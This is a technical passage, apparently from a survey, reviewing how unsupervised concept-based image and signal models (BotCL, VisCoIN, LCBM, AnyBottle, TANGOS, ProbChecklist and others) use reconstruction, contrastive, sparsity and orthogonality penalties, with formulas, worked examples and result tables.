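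The contrastive version compares pairs of images. It rescales the activations to $\hat{t} = 2t - 1$, so that 1 means "present" and −1 means "absent". It then treats $\sigma(\hat{t}^\top \hat{t}')$ as the probability that two images belong to the same class, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If two images agree fully on three concepts, the product is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Before weighting for class imbalance, the loss is 0.05 if the images do belong to the same class and 3.05 if they don't.

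The remaining terms regulate the concepts. Two of them use the *concept feature* $v_\kappa = F a_\kappa$, which summarizes the image features where BotCL found the concept.

- **Individual consistency** ($L_{\text{con}}$) is the negative of the average cosine similarity between a concept's features in different images. It rewards a concept for picking out the same kind of thing each time.
- **Mutual distinctiveness** ($L_{\text{dis}}$) is the average cosine similarity between the mean features of different concepts, so it is a diversity penalty.
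- **Quantisation** ($L_{\text{qua}}$) averages $(|\hat{t}_\kappa| - 1)^2$, which pushes activations towards 0 or 1. An activation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1, and one of 0.95 a penalty of only 0.01.

The default weights are 0.1 for the extra task, 0.01 for consistency, 0.05 for distinctiveness and 0.1 for quantisation.

### Why reconstruction suits digits better than birds

The researchers tested both versions on the bird photographs from the earlier experiments, 200 classes of ImageNet (a large photograph collection), MNIST, and synthetic images made of simple shapes. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, an ordinary network, and SENN.

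| Model | Birds | ImageNet | MNIST | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| SENN | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.983 | 0.785 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.980 | 0.998 |

Reconstruction was ahead only on MNIST, by 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to position. A 7 almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so a decoder that receives "sharp angle: present" can draw it in the right place. But a bird's head can be anywhere in a photograph, and the activation doesn't include its location.

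Suppose an image has 100 pixels, all black (0) except one white (1), and a concept correctly detects the white pixel. If that pixel is always in the same place, the decoder can rebuild the image perfectly. If it is equally likely to be anywhere, the decoder's best output is a uniform 0.01, which gives a squared error of 0.99. Ignoring the concept and predicting all black gives an error of 1. A perfect detector therefore barely reduces the reconstruction loss, and training may use the concepts for something else, such as overall brightness.

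Position is probably only part of the explanation. SENN also trains with reconstruction, and it scored 98.4% on the shapes, 20 points higher than BotCL with reconstruction. SENN doesn't push its activations towards 0 or 1, and its weights vary from image to image, so it can pass on more information through the same number of concepts. Reconstruction seems to lower accuracy most when the bottleneck is also very narrow.

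The contrastive term avoids the problem by not requiring the concepts to represent the whole input. It uses only the class labels, which the prediction loss already uses, and rewards the model for giving images of the same class the same activations. If some birds of a species are flying and others are perching, a "spread wings" concept would increase this loss. The contrastive version therefore finds concepts that are better for classification, but it does not ensure that they represent anything else in the picture.

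When the researchers varied the weights, the contrastive term almost always improved accuracy, with the largest gains on the birds and the shapes. The consistency and distinctiveness terms hardly affected accuracy on the photographs, although setting their weights to zero lowered it slightly on the birds, and large weights made training fail. Strengthening the quantisation term reduced accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the loss of information about how much of the image a concept fills, which an activation can't encode when it has to be 0 or 1.

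### Checking the concepts against shapes and people

In the synthetic images, combinations of five shapes define the classes and ten other shapes are noise, so the researchers could check the concepts themselves against the shapes that matter. For each concept, they measured how often the area it attends to overlaps each of the five shapes. From this they calculated *completeness* (how well a concept covers the shape matched to it), *purity* (whether it covers only that shape) and *distinctiveness* (how much the concepts differ in what they cover).

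They compared BotCL with two standard ways of summarising data: k-means, which groups similar image features, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the features vary most.

| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
| PCA | 5 | 0.458 | 0.170 | 0.298 | 0.571 |
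| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| PCA | 15 | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.645 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |

With 15 concepts, BotCL did best on every metric except purity. It reached 99.8% accuracy even though several of its concepts merged shapes that a person would keep apart. Concepts from k-means almost never covered more than one shape.

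The researchers also recruited 20 people per concept for MNIST and 30 for the birds. Participants saw images with the attention map of one concept and chose phrases to describe it, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. They chose a description 82.5% of the time for MNIST and 87.4% for the birds, compared with 12.2% and 21.2% for random scribbles. Pairs of participants chose the same description 58% of the time for MNIST and 53% for the birds, compared with 84% and 60% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand.

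These are good results for concepts without labels, especially on the birds. But the study gives little evidence that the bird concepts were distinct. The overlap between descriptions was 0.549 for BotCL, 0.512 for the hand-marked regions and 0.574 for the scribbles, so this measure barely separates good concepts from random ones.

A decoder offers another way to examine concepts. On MNIST, switching off one concept turned a rebuilt 9 into something like a 0, which suggests the concept represented the lower part of the 9's vertical stroke. Switching off another made a circle appear at the top of a 7, so that concept apparently represented the *absence* of a circle, which would be hard to guess from a heat map.

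### Viewing concepts through an image generator

This kind of test needs a decoder that produces recognisable pictures, and ordinary decoders produce poor ones for large photographs. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) replaces the decoder with a pretrained image generator. Its model, VisCoIN, learns a small translator $\Omega$ that converts concept activations $\Phi(x)$ into the generator's internal code. The generator $G$ then produces the picture $\tilde{x} = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$. To see what a concept means, a user multiplies its activation by up to about 4 and watches the picture change. Doing this for one bird concept made the red eye larger.

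The reconstruction loss is

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde{x}, x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(x)\big).$$

The first two terms compare the pixels of the original and rebuilt pictures. LPIPS compares the pictures using the features of a trained network, which better matches how similar they look to people. The last term grows when a fixed classifier $f$ gives different predictions for the two pictures.

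That last term is essential. The researchers removed the concepts that mattered most to each prediction, regenerated the picture and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On the birds, the median fall was 0.146 with $\gamma = 0.1$ but only 0.001 with $\gamma = 0$, even though the pictures made with $\gamma = 0$ were closer to the originals. A picture can look right without containing the details that distinguish one species from another. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.2 increased the fall to 0.236 but made the pictures noticeably less like the originals.

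VisCoIN identified 79.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary classifier it builds on and 77.2% for FLINT, an earlier concept model with an ordinary decoder. VisCoIN's rebuilt pictures also looked more like the originals than FLINT's did, although FLINT had the lower pixel error. When each model classified its own rebuilt pictures, accuracy was 58% for VisCoIN and 4.5% for FLINT, so even VisCoIN's pictures lose much of the detail it needs.

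The pictures also make the concepts seem to carry more of the input than they do. Parekh and colleagues improved the pictures by giving the generator a second set of numbers, as large as the concept activations, that plays no part in the prediction. This set controls 5 of the 14 vectors in the generator's code. Without it, the LPIPS distance on the birds rose from 0.545 to 0.584. Some concepts also changed several things at once. One made people squint and gave them more of a beard, though a user can at least see both changes.

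Generators can also help check labelled concepts. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) predict medical concepts from a generator's code, then change the code to strengthen or weaken one concept and mark the pixels that change. They argue that a code rich enough to rebuild an image should preserve rare signs that ordinary features lose. However, their average F1 score on chest x-rays was 39%, the same as for a standard concept bottleneck model. They show an advantage only in locating concepts, which they judged from example images.

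### Letting a concept carry more than one number

A reconstruction term doesn't guarantee that concepts will keep information about the input. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to track how much the concepts revealed about the images during training. In most of the models they compared, even SENN and the reconstruction version of BotCL, mutual information fell as the concepts became better at predicting the label.

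They think the cause is that each concept can pass on only one number. In their own model, LCBM, each concept has a yes-or-no score $\hat{c}_j$ and a vector $\mathbf{c}_j$ with further details. The decoder receives $\hat{c}_j \mathbf{c}_j$, which is zero if the concept is absent and the whole vector if it is present. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(c)\big).$$

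The first term rewards rebuilding the image and the second rewards predicting the label. The third keeps each concept's frequency close to a chosen rate, such as 20%. It applies to the average over a batch, so a concept can be clearly present in a fifth of the images and clearly absent from the rest.

LCBM's reconstruction error was about half of SENN's on the odd-or-even digit task (0.32 against 0.62), though the two were equal on the birds. Its concepts also matched human labels better, with F1 scores of 0.88 on the digit task (against 0.61 for SENN) and 0.55 on the birds (against 0.41 for SENN and 0.37 for contrastive BotCL). In a study, 72 participants were better at spotting the odd one out among images of an LCBM concept than of a BotCL concept, by up to 25 percentage points.

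The vectors make the model harder to interpret. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a "vehicle" concept whose vector also records colour and size. The classifier calculates its weights from these vectors, so two images with the same list of concepts can receive different predictions, for reasons that aren't visible in the list. This resembles concept leakage, except that here it is part of the design. LCBM may preserve more of the input partly because its concepts include information that their names don't describe.

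### When carrying less of the input helps

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) takes the opposite approach and drops reconstruction. It keeps SENN's three requirements but measures fidelity by accuracy, on the grounds that a model can't predict the class well without the relevant information. The model has 50 concepts and uses an average of five per class. Each concept counts for a class, against it or not at all, and those that count all have equal weight.

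Q-SENN scored 85.9% on the birds and 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 86.7% and 76.1% for an ordinary network. It scored higher than the ordinary network, 67.3% to 39.4%, on a version of the bird dataset with artificial backgrounds. In that version, each species appears against its own type of background in training, but this link is broken in the test.

Here a model does better by ignoring much of the image, including the background, which a good reconstruction would have to reproduce. Concepts that represent more of the input therefore aren't always more useful. But accuracy can't replace reconstruction as a test of coverage, because the single "odd" concept for digits would have perfect fidelity by this definition. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people can measure how interpretable their concepts are.

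### Distinct concepts can miss most of the input

A diversity penalty can't replace these terms. The two corner-pixel concepts from earlier are distinct but miss the digit, and concepts learned from a signal can fail in the same way.

Concepts can be distinct and still ignore most of the input. For example, two concepts for a day of hourly heart rates could be the average of the first two hours and the average of the last two. They share no readings, so a penalty on overlapping gradient attributions is exactly zero, and increasing its weight changes nothing. But they ignore 20 of the 24 readings, so a patient whose heart rate is 80 all day has the same concept activations as one whose rate is 80 except for six hours at 150 around midday.

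Two perpendicular directions span only two of this input's 24 dimensions. Similarly, a model with 20 concepts can span at most 20 of the 784 dimensions of a 784-pixel image, however distinct the concepts are. Its concepts therefore need to lie along directions that capture much of the variation between images, and a diversity penalty doesn't favor those directions.

With five concepts on synthetic shapes, PCA had the most distinct concepts of the methods in the table, at 0.298, but the lowest completeness, at 0.458. Measures of diversity can also miss when concepts leave out too much of the input. Q-SENN's measure checks whether a class's five most heavily weighted concepts focus on different places in the image, so five concepts that each focused on a different patch of sky would get a perfect score.

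Distinct concepts can also fail to predict the label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *completeness score* for concepts that explain an existing model:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of random guessing}}.$$

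If the model is 95% accurate, the concepts alone allow 80% and guessing gives 10%, the completeness score is (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 0.82. Concepts can be independent and completely distinct and still score zero. For example, the label might be "yes" when an odd number of ten fair coins land heads, with one concept for each of the first nine coins. Whatever those nine show, the last coin is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the best possible accuracy without it is 50%, the same as guessing.

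Yeh and colleagues therefore train concepts with separate terms for completeness and distinctness. However, their score concerns the label, so the "odd" concept for digits would also get a perfect score under their method.

Rewarding coverage can produce distinct concepts, even though the reverse doesn't hold. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start with an accurate but opaque "teacher" model and a large pool of candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from many learned directions. They add concepts one at a time. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible using the concepts chosen so far and calculate the remaining error $R$. They then look at parts of the input that matter to the teacher but not to the current concepts, and choose the candidate found there with the highest score

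$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists candidate $j$'s activations over the whole dataset. An exact copy of a concept already in the set scores zero, because a least-squares fit leaves no error that the chosen concepts could still explain. The method therefore avoids exact duplicates without a diversity penalty.

On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a classifier using the whole pool, and its accuracy was at most two points below the teacher's on all six. Choosing concepts at random raised the average number of concepts from 145 to 231 and widened the average gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points. AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on skin lesions, the hardest case, but 27 or fewer on three of the easier datasets.

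AnyBottle covers the teacher's behaviour, not the image. Stammer and colleagues point out that AnyBottle can't find a concept missing from the pool, and that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, the chosen concepts will reproduce that shortcut.

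## Penalising the parts of the input each concept reacts to

Two concepts can both help to rebuild a digit while reacting to almost the same strokes, so rewarding concepts for covering the input doesn't ensure that they react to different parts of it. A more direct remedy is to measure which input values each concept reacts to and penalise overlap. Jeffares and colleagues' method, TANGOS, does this with gradient attributions, and Makhija and colleagues used it to separate the concepts in ProbChecklist.

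Jeffares and colleagues designed TANGOS to improve accuracy on tables of data, not to produce readable concepts. Each column of a table, such as age or cholesterol, has its own meaning, but pixels and hourly readings matter mostly in combination, which causes some of the problems below.

### Computing the two penalties

TANGOS acts on the units of a hidden layer, which in a concept-based model are the concepts. The *specialisation* term is a sparsity penalty on input values per concept:

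$$L_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert a^i(x_b)\rVert_1.$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a training batch, $k$ is the number of units, and $\lVert a^i(x_b)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of unit $i$'s attributions, known as its L1 norm. The *orthogonalisation* term is a diversity penalty, which averages over all $C = k(k-1)/2$ pairs of units:

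$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|a^i(x_b)\cdot a^j(x_b)|}{\lVert a^i(x_b)\rVert_2\,\lVert a^j(x_b)\rVert_2}.$$

The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between two attribution vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training adds $\lambda_1 L_{\text{spec}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{orth}}$ to the prediction loss.

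Suppose a model computes three concepts from four heart-rate readings, and their attributions for one patient are as follows:

| Concept | Attribution | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |

The specialisation term is the average norm, 1.27. Concepts 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.96, and the other two pairs have a cosine of 0, so the orthogonalisation term is 0.32. If training moves concept 2 to the third reading, with attribution (0, 0, 1, 0), the specialisation term falls to 1.13 and the orthogonalisation term falls to 0.

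The L1 norm matters because a sum of squares wouldn't reward sparsity. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) both have squared entries that add up to 1, but their L1 norms are 1.4 and 1.

The cosine term alone doesn't prevent overlap. If one concept is the sum of two readings and another is their difference, their attributions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0 even though both concepts depend on the same two readings. The L1 term discourages this because each of these vectors has an L1 norm of 2, while a vector of the same Euclidean length along a single reading, (1.41, 0), has an L1 norm of 1.41.

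Jeffares and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together on six datasets, and using both gave the lowest error on five. The cosine term alone produced more than half of the improvement on four datasets. The L1 term alone made predictions worse than no penalty on two. They suggest that the L1 term can push units towards the same few inputs if nothing keeps them apart.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation in a large layer. A layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs, so TANGOS picks 50 at random for each input and averages over those. In the researchers' tests, training time grew in proportion to the number of sampled pairs, and very low sampling rates still gave good accuracy.

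The orthogonalisation term is averaged over pairs of concepts, so one duplicate has less effect on it when there are more concepts. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs, and one exact duplicate adds only about 0.005 to the term if all other pairs are perpendicular. A penalty weight that separates concepts in a small model may therefore leave isolated duplicates in a larger one. ProbChecklist largely avoids this by comparing only concepts from the same image or signal, so an image with two concepts has just one pair.

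### Why distinct units can predict better

Jeffares and colleagues compared TANGOS with six other regularisers, and with no regulariser, on 20 public datasets of at most 1,000 examples each. TANGOS had the lowest error on ten and the second lowest on six. Its average rank among the eight options was 1.9 for predicting a number and 1.7 for predicting a class. The next best, L2 regularisation, which shrinks a network's weights, averaged 3.4 and 2.7. Tests comparing TANGOS with L2 gave p-values of 0.006 and 0.026.

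TANGOS sometimes beat the next best method by very little. On wine quality, its error was 0.637 against 0.639, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The gap on credit approval was more convincing, at 0.369 against 0.402. TANGOS also brought only small gains to a stronger type of network, a transformer for tables, raising its accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on two larger datasets.

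The researchers also looked at why L2 and *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, had made attributions more alike on the temperature-forecasting data. Because dropout can switch off any unit, the network benefits from having several that do the same job. L2 made the attributions about as sparse as TANGOS did, but the units seemed to end up using the same weighted set of inputs, so sparse attributions aren't necessarily distinct.

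To explain why distinct units might improve accuracy, Jeffares and colleagues treat the units as an *ensemble*, a group of simple predictors whose outputs the network combines. If unit $i$ predicts $T_i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, the combined prediction is $f = \sum_i \alpha_i T_i$. A 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby states that

$$(f-y)^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i (T_i - y)^2 - \sum_i \alpha_i (T_i - f)^2.$$

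The left side is the error of the combined prediction. The first sum is the average error of the individual units, and the second is their diversity. Suppose the true temperature is 30 degrees and two equally weighted units predict 27 and 32. The average squared error is 6.5 and the diversity is 6.25, so the combined prediction of 29.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If both units predicted 27, the diversity would be zero and the combined prediction would have a squared error of 9.

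On the temperature data, TANGOS was the only regulariser that reduced the combined error by increasing diversity. The others made the individual units more accurate.

This argument applies to networks that add up weighted outputs, but it applies less well to a checklist, where redundant concepts can reduce the effect of rounding errors. The tests on the 20 datasets also measured only prediction, so they don't show that people would understand the units better.

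### A digit detector with a recognisable job

Jeffares and colleagues also trained two image networks on MNIST, one with TANGOS and one without, and examined the ten units in the layer before the output. The units' heat maps overlapped heavily without the penalties, whereas with them each unit reacted to a smaller area, with little overlap between units.

One unit from the penalised network seemed to detect whether the lower left of the digit contained a closed loop. Its activations were strongly positive for 0, 2, 6 and 8, where the loop was closed, and strongly negative for 3, 5 and 9, where it was open. They were closer to zero for digits with neither shape.

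The researchers could check this interpretation against the weights that connect the unit to each digit class. The weights for 0, 2, 6 and 8 were all positive (0.74 to 1.53) and those for 3, 5 and 9 were all negative (−0.60 to −1.76), so the network uses the unit in the way its name suggests. This is better evidence than a heat map alone, which shows where a unit reacts but not what it detects. But the researchers analysed only this one unit this closely, and they based their description on a dozen images.

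### Heat maps in ProbChecklist

Makhija and colleagues applied the same two penalties to ProbChecklist, gradually increasing their weights during training. They examined the concepts for the second image in each sequence, where the condition is that the digit is odd. The heat maps of these concepts had been almost identical without the penalties, but became distinct with a sparsity weight of 10 and a cosine weight of 1.

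The researchers show one example each of seven digits. The upper-half concept, the supposed horizontal line or slight curve, is true for 5, 7, 8 and 9. The researchers suggest that the curves at the top of 0 and 2 are too deep to count. The central concept, the supposed vertical line, is true for 4, 5, 7 and 9. Both concepts are true only for 5, 7 and 9, the three odd digits shown.

The examples don't include 1 or 3, which would be useful tests. A plain 1 has a vertical line but nothing horizontal at the top, while a 3 has a curve at the top but no vertical line. If the paper's descriptions of the concepts are right, each of these odd digits should get only one tick, like the even digits 4 and 8. If both get two ticks, the descriptions are wrong. Either way, seven heat maps are too few to establish what the concepts mean.

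The intensive-care signals are harder to interpret. With a sparsity weight of 0.1 and a cosine weight of 10, one heart-rate concept reacted mainly to hours 11 to 16. In plots of eight patients, it was false for the four whose heart rate rose suddenly around then and true for the four whose rate was steady or fluctuated slightly. A true concept counts towards predicting death, so a sudden rise would lower the predicted risk. Most clinicians would probably find that strange unless the steady rates were also abnormal.

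The same penalties produced two distinct concepts for white blood cell count. One depended on hours 3 to 8 and was true when the count rose and then fell, which happened in two of the eight patients. In the other six, the count dipped first.

The evidence is weaker for diastolic blood pressure. Makhija and colleagues compared the heat maps of its two matching concepts at several penalty weights but don't report that any weight separated them. They do say the penalties helped them match concepts to patterns in the signals, such as sudden changes in slope, and that without penalties it was very hard to explain what the model had learned.

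### How much accuracy the penalties cost

Makhija and colleagues report the drop in accuracy only for the digits. The table gives all their results. *Specificity* is the share of negatives that the model classifies correctly.

| Concepts per image | Sparsity weight | Cosine weight | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 95.48% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 82.9% |
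| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 93.40% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 92.88% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 79.28% | 97.8% | 73.3% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 97.20% | 93.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 97.04% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 96.96% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 78.88% | 84.4% | 77.5% | 49.1% |

The mild penalties lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points, but this drop may be mostly due to chance. In a separate experiment without penalties, checklists with two concepts per image averaged 92.8% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The unpenalised 95.48% therefore looks like a lucky run, and both mildly penalised checklists did slightly better than the average. The same is true with four concepts per image, where the unpenalised average was 96.8%.

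The strong penalties lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points, far more than chance would explain. Both strongly penalised checklists scored slightly below the 79.56% for always answering "no", though they find most of the 511 positives among the 2,500 test sequences. With two concepts per image, the strongly penalised checklist finds about 500 positives and raises about 530 false alarms, compared with about 100 false alarms without penalties. (The counts with penalties imply an accuracy of about 78.3%, so the printed 79.28% may be a point too high.) With four concepts per image, it finds about 430 positives and raises about 450 false alarms, compared with 475 positives and about 35 false alarms without penalties.

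The heat maps suggest a reason for the false alarms. When two concepts are duplicates, each image contributes either zero or two ticks. The separated concepts for the second image sometimes give one tick, as they do for a 4 or an 8. Suppose all four images work this way, with two ticks when an image meets its condition. A total of six could then come from three images that meet their conditions and one with no ticks, where the answer should be "yes", or from two that meet their conditions and two with one tick each, where the answer should be "no". A rule based on the total number of ticks would get one of these cases wrong.

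The examples look better with four concepts per image, as odd digits have at least three ticks and even digits at most one. But a positive sequence could still have as few as nine ticks, three for each condition it meets, while a negative one could have as many as ten. A model that could learn to require both concepts wouldn't have this problem. Some of the drop in performance may come from combining distinct concepts with a checklist, rather than from the penalties alone.

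Makhija and colleagues conclude that accuracy is more sensitive to the sparsity weight than to the cosine weight. Their results partly support this. When they kept the cosine weight at 1 and raised the sparsity weight from 0.01 to 10, accuracy fell by 14 points with two concepts and 18 with four. But this was a thousandfold increase, and they never tried a cosine weight above 1 on the digits. They also tried no sparsity weight between 1, which reduced accuracy only a little, and 10, which reduced it a lot.

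### Low penalties without clearer concepts

The L1 term can fall without any concept depending on fewer inputs. Suppose a model predicts from a weighted sum of concepts. Dividing a concept's activation by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 reduces the concept's L1 norm by a factor of 10, but leaves the predictions and the shape of the heat map unchanged.

A checklist has no weights that could compensate in this way, but ProbChecklist's concepts are probabilities, which can get too close to 0 or 1. Networks usually produce probabilities with a sigmoid, $p = \sigma(z)$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to any input is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of $z$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. When $p$ is near 0 or 1, the sigmoid is *saturated*, or nearly flat, so small changes to any input have almost no effect on $p$.

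For example, let a concept depend on the average brightness $m$ of all 784 pixels, with $p = \sigma(s(m - 0.1))$. For an image with $m = 0.2$, the L1 norm is $s\,p(1-p)$:

| Steepness $s$ | Activation $p$ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 |

Making the concept ten times as steep reduces the penalty more than 400-fold, even though the concept still depends equally on every pixel. Images with a brightness very close to 0.1 would have larger gradients, but if the training set contains few of them, they add little to the average.

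Researchers working on autoencoders described both problems long before TANGOS. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) added the sum of the squared derivatives of all hidden units to an autoencoder's loss, to make its representation less sensitive to small changes in the input. They point out that sigmoid units can reduce this penalty by saturating, and that the penalty alone would favour a useless constant representation. Having to reconstruct the input prevents a constant representation. They also made the encoder and decoder share weights, so that the encoder couldn't shrink its activations for the decoder to enlarge again. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) explains that units that are mostly inactive can have small derivatives even without a penalty on them, because they can lie in the flat part of their activation function.

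Dividing an attribution vector's L1 norm by its L2 norm is a simple way to check whether the concept is sparse. The ratio is 1 if the concept depends on a single pixel and 28 if it depends equally on all 784. Rescaling and saturation don't change the ratio, because both multiply every entry by the same number. In the brightness example, the ratio is 28 at both levels of steepness, so the concept has not become sparse.

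Even this ratio can be misleading, because it is computed for one image at a time. For example, a concept's activation might be the brightness of the brightest pixel. For almost any image, small changes affect the activation only if they alter that pixel, so the attribution has a single non-zero entry. But the brightest pixel differs from image to image, so across images the concept depends on all the pixels.

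The cosine term in the formula that Makhija and colleagues print lacks the absolute value used in TANGOS. The absolute value makes a concept and its exact negation count as complete duplicates, which is sensible because each can be inferred from the other. By the printed formula, "has a vertical line" and "has no vertical line" have a cosine of −1, which makes them *more* distinct than two concepts that depend on separate halves of the image. In a checklist, a concept and its negation always contribute exactly one tick between them, so the pair provides no information.

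The missing absolute value could have a large effect. At a cosine weight of 1, making every perpendicular pair of attributions point in opposite directions would lower the total loss by 1. By comparison, a model that gives every sequence the same 20.44% chance of being positive has a prediction loss of 0.51. Training would therefore strongly favour opposed attributions. The code may include the absolute value even though the printed formula doesn't.

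The cosine term can also separate concepts that should overlap. A clinician may want to know both whether a patient's heart rate jumped and whether it stayed high. With three hourly readings, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the jump is $x_2 - x_1$, with attribution (−1, 1, 0), and the later level is $(x_2 + x_3)/2$, with attribution (0, 0.5, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.5, so the term penalises the pair, although a patient can have either one without the other. Training could reduce the penalty by moving them to different parts of the day, but then they would no longer describe the same event.

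Conversely, two concepts can have attributions with a cosine of zero and still be redundant. If one concept is the heart rate at hour 10 and another is the heart rate at hour 11, their attributions are perpendicular, but the two values are nearly the same for most patients. Neighbouring pixels are often similar too. A penalty on attributions can't detect this redundancy because it compares only which inputs the concepts depend on. To find such duplicates, researchers would need to compare the concepts' activations across many examples.

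### Computing gradients for large inputs

A gradient penalty makes training slower. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards and then passes derivatives backwards once. Computing the attributions takes one backward pass per concept for each example, so 20 concepts require 20 passes, regardless of the image's size. The computer then has to differentiate the attributions themselves to find how changing the network's weights would change the penalty.

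Computing the derivatives takes much more work when the network's output is as large as its input. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) train networks to convert images from one collection into images from another, such as upright digits into rotated ones. They want each input pixel to affect only a few output pixels. For a 128 by 128 pixel grey image, computing all the derivatives would take 16,384 backward passes.

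They avoid this by changing several random pixels at once. If $z$ is a random vector that is zero for most pixels and $\delta$ is a small number, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left\lVert\frac{g(x+\delta z)-g(x)}{\delta}\right\rVert_1,$$

where $g$ is the network. This needs only one extra forward pass per sample of $z$. The researchers prove that if one counts the affected outputs this way, the average count, suitably scaled, is close to the number of non-zero derivatives. With 784 pixels, five changed at a time and outputs that each depend on at most 40 pixels, it is between 90% and 100% of the true number.

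The proof applies to counts, but the training penalty adds up the sizes of the changes, so the penalty can fall just because everything shrinks. In this task, the output has to look like a real image from the second collection, which limits shrinking, but concept activations have no such target.

Shrestha and colleagues also had to replace *instance normalisation*, a common layer in image networks that rescales each value using the average and spread over the whole image. This layer makes every output depend on every pixel, so no penalty weight can make the network's derivatives truly sparse. They used a version that doesn't mix positions instead and saw no loss of quality. A concept extractor with layers that average over the whole image could have the same problem.

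For signals, *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes a penalty on the derivatives of a decoder, which turns a few hidden variables back into measurements. Computing this penalty directly takes one backward pass per measurement for every random sample of the hidden variables. With ten signals recorded hourly for 24 hours and ten samples, that would be 2,400 passes per patient, so the paper derives a method that needs less computation. Penalising the extractor instead, as ProbChecklist does, would need only one pass per concept.

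Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, handle much larger numbers of derivatives in language models. They train one sparse autoencoder on the input of a layer and another on its output, and add an L1 penalty so that each output concept depends on few input concepts. With about 32,000 concepts on each side and 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per batch, there are about a trillion derivatives. But only 32 concepts on each side are active at a time, so the researchers need only a 32 by 32 block for each token, which reduces the number of derivatives by a factor of about a million. They also derived a formula that replaces the repeated backward passes with three matrix multiplications and some operations that take little compute.

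Training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary sparse autoencoder. Most of the extra time probably comes from training two autoencoders instead of one, since two ordinary ones would take about 66 minutes, leaving only about six for the derivative penalty. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which recommends the same shortcuts for its own derivative penalty, however, describes this training as about twice as slow as training with a standard L1 penalty on activations.

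The penalty made the connections between concepts much sparser, and the autoencoders rebuilt their inputs only slightly less well. Farnik and colleagues also found that the function linking the two sets of concepts was close to linear, so its derivatives describe larger changes well. This is an advantage over the saturated sigmoid and the brightest-pixel concept, where the derivative at one input is a poor guide to the function elsewhere. However, the concepts were about as interpretable as those from ordinary sparse autoencoders, judging by how well a language model could use a written description of each concept to predict when it would be active.

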